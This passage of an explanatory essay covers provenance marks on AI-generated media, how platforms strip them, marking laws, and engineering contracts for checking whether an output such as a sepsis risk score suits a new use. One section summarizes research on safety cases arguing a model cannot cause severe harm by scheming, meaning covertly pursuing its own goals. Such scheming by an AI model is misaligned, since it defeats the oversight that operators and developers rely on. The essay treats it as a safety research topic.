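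Copying and pasting usually transfers only the words. A screenshot is a new image file with none of the original's metadata, the information stored in the file alongside the image. Social media platforms often remove metadata when they compress uploads, partly to save space and partly to protect privacy, since a photo's metadata can include where it was taken.

Provenance marks can be lost without bad intent, but some people remove them deliberately. OpenAI put a visible logo and an invisible provenance record on videos from its generator Sora. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) found that tutorials for removing the logo appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the latest version's release.

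### Content Credentials on social media

The invisible records on Sora videos follow Content Credentials, a standard for images, video and other media from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that creates an image adds statements to the file, such as which model generated it. It also adds a digital signature and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes a pixel, the image no longer matches the hash, and changing a statement makes the signature invalid. But if someone deletes the whole record, the file looks like one that never had a record.

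In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with this marker to eight major social platforms. According to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the marker. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a description that viewers could easily miss. This was a small test, but platforms process uploads automatically, so we can learn a good deal from one video about how they handle similar ones.

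Audits of the labels that users see don't measure whether the provenance record stays with the file. A platform can read an image's Content Credentials, display "AI-generated", and then remove the credentials, so anyone who downloads the image won't see the label. In one audit of labels in 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or about a third.

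Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results were still inconsistent, partly because the companies use different formats. OpenAI and Google use Content Credentials, while Meta uses a simpler metadata tag from IPTC, a standards body for the news media. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* infers from the audit which formats three of the platforms read:

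| Platform | Content Credentials | IPTC tag | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | Yes | No | Labeled OpenAI's and Google's content but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | Only the simpler version | Yes | Labeled OpenAI's and Meta's content but not Google's |
| Instagram | No | Yes | Labeled some of Meta's images |

Google's credentials were valid but more complex than the ones Pinterest could read. So even when an AI company marks its output properly, the next company may not recognize the mark. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both credentials and IPTC's own tag. It has an interest in promoting that tag, but the advice fits the results.

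C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Membership does not show that TikTok keeps a video's credentials after upload. Someone would have to repeat the Washington Post's test to find out whether TikTok has changed its practice.

### Watermarks and fingerprints as a backup

C2PA's standard allows for a backup when metadata disappears. The creator stores a copy of the provenance record in an online database and embeds an identifier in the image as an invisible watermark. If a platform strips the metadata, software can read the identifier from the watermark and retrieve the record. A good watermark can survive compression and sometimes a screenshot, but heavy editing can destroy it.

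A fingerprint works without changing the image. Software calculates a code from what the image looks like, so that slightly different copies get similar codes, then searches the database for a close match. But two different images can also look similar. With a billion images in the database and a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match with each, a search would return one wrong image on average. Combining fingerprints with watermarks helps, because a fingerprint can find an image whose watermark is gone and expose a watermark copied onto a different picture.

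This backup suits pictures much better than the outputs in most of the chains described so far. A sepsis score of 0.31 has no room for a hidden pattern, and hundreds of patients may have the same score. A one-line lab interpretation is also too short for a reliable text watermark, which works by slightly changing how often a model chooses certain words. For a score or a short text, the practical equivalent is an identifier in the next column that links to the full record. An engineer who copies only the score will lose the identifier.

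### Duties to mark content and keep the marks

The EU and California now require some of this marking by law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, though the July amendment gave systems already on the market a few extra months. It does not cover tools that help with standard editing or that do not substantially change what the user supplied.

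Under the Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility. The AI company must still add a machine-readable mark to the text, even when an editor's review allows a news site to omit the notice to readers. This is similar to HL7's approach, which records human review without erasing the AI's part.

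California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. It covers AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. Companies must put a hidden disclosure in this content that identifies the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They must also offer a free tool for detecting content their systems generated. These main duties took effect on August 2, 2026, after a delay.

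From January 1, 2027, California will also require large online platforms to show users the provenance data in uploaded content if it follows a widely adopted standard. Platforms will be barred from knowingly stripping this data where keeping it is technically feasible. If California enforces this, all eight platforms in the Washington Post's test may have to change how they process videos. Article 50 has no comparable duty for platforms, so a platform in Europe could still remove a mark that the AI company had to add.

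Neither law would have done much to prevent the misuse of the sepsis scores. A hospital database is not a large online platform, and a risk score probably doesn't count as generated content under either law. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to stop people from mistaking AI-generated media for real recordings or human writing, but the bed-planning team could know that software produced the scores and still misuse them.

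### Proof of origin and fitness for a use

A provenance record can show where an output came from, but not whether it suits a new purpose. The Zestimate's origin at Zillow was well known, but that did not make it a sound basis for cash offers. Content Credentials have the same limit. A valid signature on a photograph can show that a particular camera took it and that nobody has altered it since, but the scene could still have been staged.

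For the sepsis score, a full provenance record would identify the model version and show whether a nurse had reviewed the flag. It would show when the prediction was made, but not necessarily when the hospital last tested the model. The patient group, the quantity predicted and the threshold might be in the linked model card, if the card is complete. The record is useful mainly because it lets someone compare these details with the new use, though someone would still have to make that comparison.

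It is particularly easy to read too much into evidence of human review. HL7 suggests that people may be able to rely on an AI result "with less scrutiny" if a person has verified it. That is reasonable when the result is used for the same purpose. The doctor who approved "probably caused by lisinopril" may not have needed to know the cause, having planned to repeat the blood test whether it was the drug, kidney disease or a damaged sample. But a research team counting the side effects of lisinopril does need to know. If the team treats the doctor's approval as confirmation, it will count a side effect that nobody has established.

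## Checking an output at the point of reuse

Assume-guarantee contracts are a standard way for engineers to check whether a component suits a new use. A contract pairs an assumption about the component's inputs and surroundings with a guarantee about what the component does when that assumption holds. Engineers may join two components only if the first component's guarantee satisfies the second's assumption. A thermometer that guarantees Celsius readings between −40 and 60 suits a heating controller that assumes Celsius readings between −50 and 80, but not one that assumes Fahrenheit.

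*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines a component as satisfying its contract if the assumption is false or the guarantee is true, so a component can't break its contract when someone uses it outside the assumption. If the sepsis software's contract covered only the tested wards, the software did not violate it when 15.4% of its flags were right for routine patients. Whoever connects the bed-planning program has to check the assumption, because the sepsis software will seem to be working normally.

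Spera proved that two safe components can produce a forbidden result together. Contracts do not rule this out, because they cover only the properties engineers write into them.

### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in software reused from Ariane 4. In a unit that measures the rocket's angle and movement, the software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number became too large and the unit shut down. Its backup ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier.

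The failed unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three, including the one for horizontal speed, were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit under the conditions of that flight path.

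The calculation aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running until about 40 seconds into the flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late interruption, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

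In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) call the loss a reuse specification error. They argue that the code should have stated the limit as a precondition, which must hold before a routine runs. They think any competent review team would then have checked it, which would probably have prevented the loss.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts this. The engineers considered an excessive value improbable, so they might never have written the precondition. They might also have written it wrongly, as Jézéquel and Meyer did in their own example, which accepts any negative number. And reviewers would have needed the flight path, which the partners had left out.

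Garlington is right that writing down an assumption does not help unless someone checks it against the new use. Garlington and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board both point out that a realistic test of the whole system could have exposed the fault without any contract. But a clearly stated limit would have given engineers a reason to run that test. The board recommended both measures, asking engineers to make every restriction on a device's use explicit to reviewers and to include flight-path data in specifications and tests.

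### Parts built for unknown systems

Many suppliers sell safety-related parts without knowing which product will contain them. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a safety element out of context. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from a German electronics industry association, explains how this works for software. The supplier guesses what safety requirements a future car will have and lists them in a safety manual, along with conditions the buyer must meet, called assumptions of use. Before installing the part, the buyer must check that the guessed requirements match the car's real ones and that the assumptions of use hold. If either check fails, the buyer must add safety measures or find another part.

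*Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chipmaker Microchip, requires whoever builds the full system to verify and fulfill every assumption of use, so one company has a clear duty to check at the point of reuse. A safety manager at Analog Devices, another chipmaker, describes a part that the company plans to certify only for cameras. A customer who wants to use it with radar would need to have it re-evaluated.

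A reusable part often contains functions that a particular car doesn't need, a problem that Ariane 5 also had. ISO 26262 allows these functions if the buyer can ensure that they stay switched off.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual for every part whose manufacturer claims compliance. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) warns buyers not to rely on a certificate instead. The standard doesn't require certificates, and the figures on one may describe only the best case. The association's checklist for a safety manual has 22 items, including the intended applications, how the part can fail and how often, restrictions on its use, and its service life. Software manufacturers must also list their design assumptions, because they can't foresee every system that will use the part.

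A model card can contain much of the same information, but nobody has to read it before using the model's output.

The standards are weaker on how to do the check. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write that ISO 26262 lacks guidance on recording and validating assumptions. They propose strong contracts for a part, which must hold in every setting, and weak contracts, which apply only in some. For a sepsis model, the quantity predicted would belong in the strong contract and each hospital's threshold in a weak one. They also accept that engineers can't reasonably express every safety condition in formal logic, so some will remain in ordinary language.

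According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, the idea of a safety element out of context puzzled component makers at first, and many criticized the standard for it. Most have since adapted, though it involves a lot of paperwork.

### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined whether a customer could reuse an AI developer's safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model was incapable of causing severe harm inside Google through scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goals. The researchers imagined a robotics company that wanted to rely on this argument when using the model to write code.

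The company couldn't do so, mainly because the argument assumed Google's own oversight of the model, which a customer doesn't get. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, far more than most customers could tolerate. The argument had unresolved weaknesses even for use inside Google.

They recommend that AI developers supply component safety cases, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries. Each one would state the conditions under which its claims hold and what the customer must do to meet them. It would describe known ways the model can fail or be attacked. It would also include test results tied to a specific configuration, so customers know when an update makes the results out of date.

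AI developers do not currently provide such cases. They might also struggle to guarantee much, since Barrett and colleagues expect that developers of the most capable models will soon be unable to argue that a model is incapable of causing serious harm. A list of conditions and known failures would still save each customer from discovering them alone.

### A contract for the sepsis score

A hospital could write a contract for its sepsis flags using the six validity conditions. Suppose the guarantee is that the software flags 90% of patients who develop sepsis, and that at least 90% of the flags that reach a doctor are right. The bed-planning team then asks to use the flags for patients in for routine operations. The version number, time limits and dates below are invented:

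| Condition | What the contract assumes | What the bed-planning team wants | Match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Version 4.2 | Version 4.2 | Yes |
| Population | Patients on the tested wards, 20% of whom develop sepsis | Routine patients, 1% of whom develop sepsis | No |
| Quantity predicted | Risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours | Need for an intensive-care bed | No |
| Threshold | The tested threshold | The same threshold | Yes |
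| Human review | A nurse reviews every flag | No review | No |
| Date | A test within the past year | A test five months ago | Yes |

To make this comparison, the hospital first has to know that the bed-planning program exists. It could close general access to the table of flags and require each team to register its name, its purpose and a contact person. Software can then compare the version, threshold and date with the provenance record attached to each flag, but a person usually has to judge whether the patients and the purpose match.

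This request has three mismatches, so the hospital should refuse it or require a retest. Adding a nurse to review the flags would not be enough, since only 47.6% of reviewed flags would be correct for routine patients. The team could instead ask for reviewed flags from the original wards. The one remaining mismatch would be that not every patient with sepsis needs intensive care, and the team could test how well the flags predict that need.

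If the hospital approves a request, it should keep checking that the conditions hold. The software flags about 22 in 100 patients on the tested wards and about 6 in 100 routine patients, so a sudden fall in the flag rate would suggest that the program's patients had changed. The hospital could spot this change before learning who developed sepsis. The flag rate wouldn't change if a nurse stopped reviewing flags, so the program should also reject any flag without a recorded review.

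Registration also gives the software's owners a list of people to warn before an update. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old version until the teams that use it have tested the new one. This prevents sudden changes, but the copy can become outdated and someone has to maintain both versions.

Updates are harder to manage when an outside company runs the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines six language model providers and finds that none of their commercial contracts guarantees a stable model or notice of changes. Four of the six use general model names that they redirect to newer models. Four also offer fixed versions, but even these may not behave identically, since OpenAI states that infrastructure changes can alter the same model's output. A customer should therefore rerun a set of test cases regularly instead of relying on the model's name.

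### How many cases a retest needs

If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A team that tests 300 representative cases and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it finds one failure, it needs about 473 cases in total, with no other failures, to reach the same conclusion.

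The 300 cases must come from the new use, and the team has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. If the bed-planning team tested 300 routine patients, the software would raise about 15 false alarms, and the team would quickly see the problem. But only about three of the 300 would develop sepsis, too few to show how often the software misses it. Even if it missed half of all cases, it would have a 12.5% chance of catching all three. To include 300 patients with sepsis, the team would need to test about 30,000 routine patients.

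Past records can make a test of that size practical. For example, researchers tested Duke's model in Ohio on records of 205,005 emergency visits. A few hundred cases are enough for a first check, but a test needs many more when missing a rare event could kill someone.

A team also can't keep drawing new samples until one passes. A system that fails on 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing a single 300-case test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

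### Models with too many uses to list

A sepsis flag has a narrow purpose, but a general-purpose language model may write code, summarize medical notes and answer customers. Its developer can't list the conditions for every use. It is also hard to guarantee how a neural network will behave. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed contracts for systems that contain neural networks, but called the networks inherently unpredictable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that ordinary software contracts don't transfer directly to language-model agents, because people instruct agents in everyday language and the same instructions can produce different results.

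Nobody can write a complete contract for such a model, but someone reusing its output needs a contract only for their particular use. A hospital that uses the model to extract allergies from medical notes can specify which notes the model reads, what it must return and who checks the result, without knowing how well it does unrelated tasks such as writing code.

Developers can also set conditions on an agent's actions, which are easier to check than its reasoning. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that another service supplies valid authorization, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within the authorized limit. Software can compare every refund with the limit without predicting what the model will do. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks a condition that code checks above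 one that appears only in the model's instructions.

When developers can't guarantee a result every time, they can estimate how often a system satisfies its contract, as in *ScenicProver* (2025). This estimate can mislead because a system also satisfies its contract whenever the contract's assumption is false. Suppose the assumption holds in 10% of runs, and the system does its job in half of those. The system satisfies its contract in 95% of runs, but a reuser needs to know that it fails in half of the runs where the assumption holds.

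Conditions that nobody thought to write down are a more serious problem. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (2026) describes twelve datasets that AI agents built and released with contracts. All twelve worked in prediction experiments, and the release documents stated five of the six conditions of use that a separate review listed. But the review also listed eight concerns about the data, of which the documents fully stated one, partly stated three, and omitted four. Checking a new use against the contracts would miss those four. A retest on real cases might catch some of them, so important uses are worth retesting even when every written condition matches.

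### Delays and workarounds

Checks can delay useful work. If reviewing one patient's chart takes five minutes, retesting on 300 patients takes 25 hours. That is a reasonable amount of work if a program will use the output to assign intensive-care beds, but too much if an engineer only wants to count last month's flags.

The amount of checking should therefore depend on the possible harm. Under IEC 61508, manufacturers can justify reusing existing software by its past record, but only at the lower two of four safety levels (IEC, 2016). A hospital could similarly approve harmless uses automatically and require a retest for anything that affects treatment.

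Urgent cases are harder, because waiting can also harm patients. When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals had good reason to try the deterioration score they already had. But a hospital could have limited the score's use at first and tested it as patients arrived, since Michigan's test used only 392 hospitalizations from the first three months.

People may also avoid the checks. An engineer with a deadline can copy the flags from a colleague's spreadsheet, just as commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike. Access controls make this harder, but they can't stop an approved user from sharing a copy. Registration is more likely to work if it takes less effort than the workaround. For example, a team could get access to low-risk data within minutes of filling in a short form. The owners could also search the database logs for unregistered programs.

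There is little evidence on how well registration works in practice. Sculley and colleagues describe a tool that lets engineers annotate the data sources and model inputs of deployed machine-learning systems. Automated checks then trace which systems use which data and confirm that every dependency has the right annotations. Sculley and colleagues write that such tools can make it much safer to move or delete data, but give no figures on errors prevented or undeclared consumers found.

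The car industry shows that suppliers and buyers can routinely exchange assumptions. This is weaker evidence for hospitals, because a chip's operating temperature is much easier to specify and measure than whether one group of patients resembles another. A hospital that introduced registration could provide better evidence by counting the unregistered programs in its logs before and after, and the requests that failed a retest.
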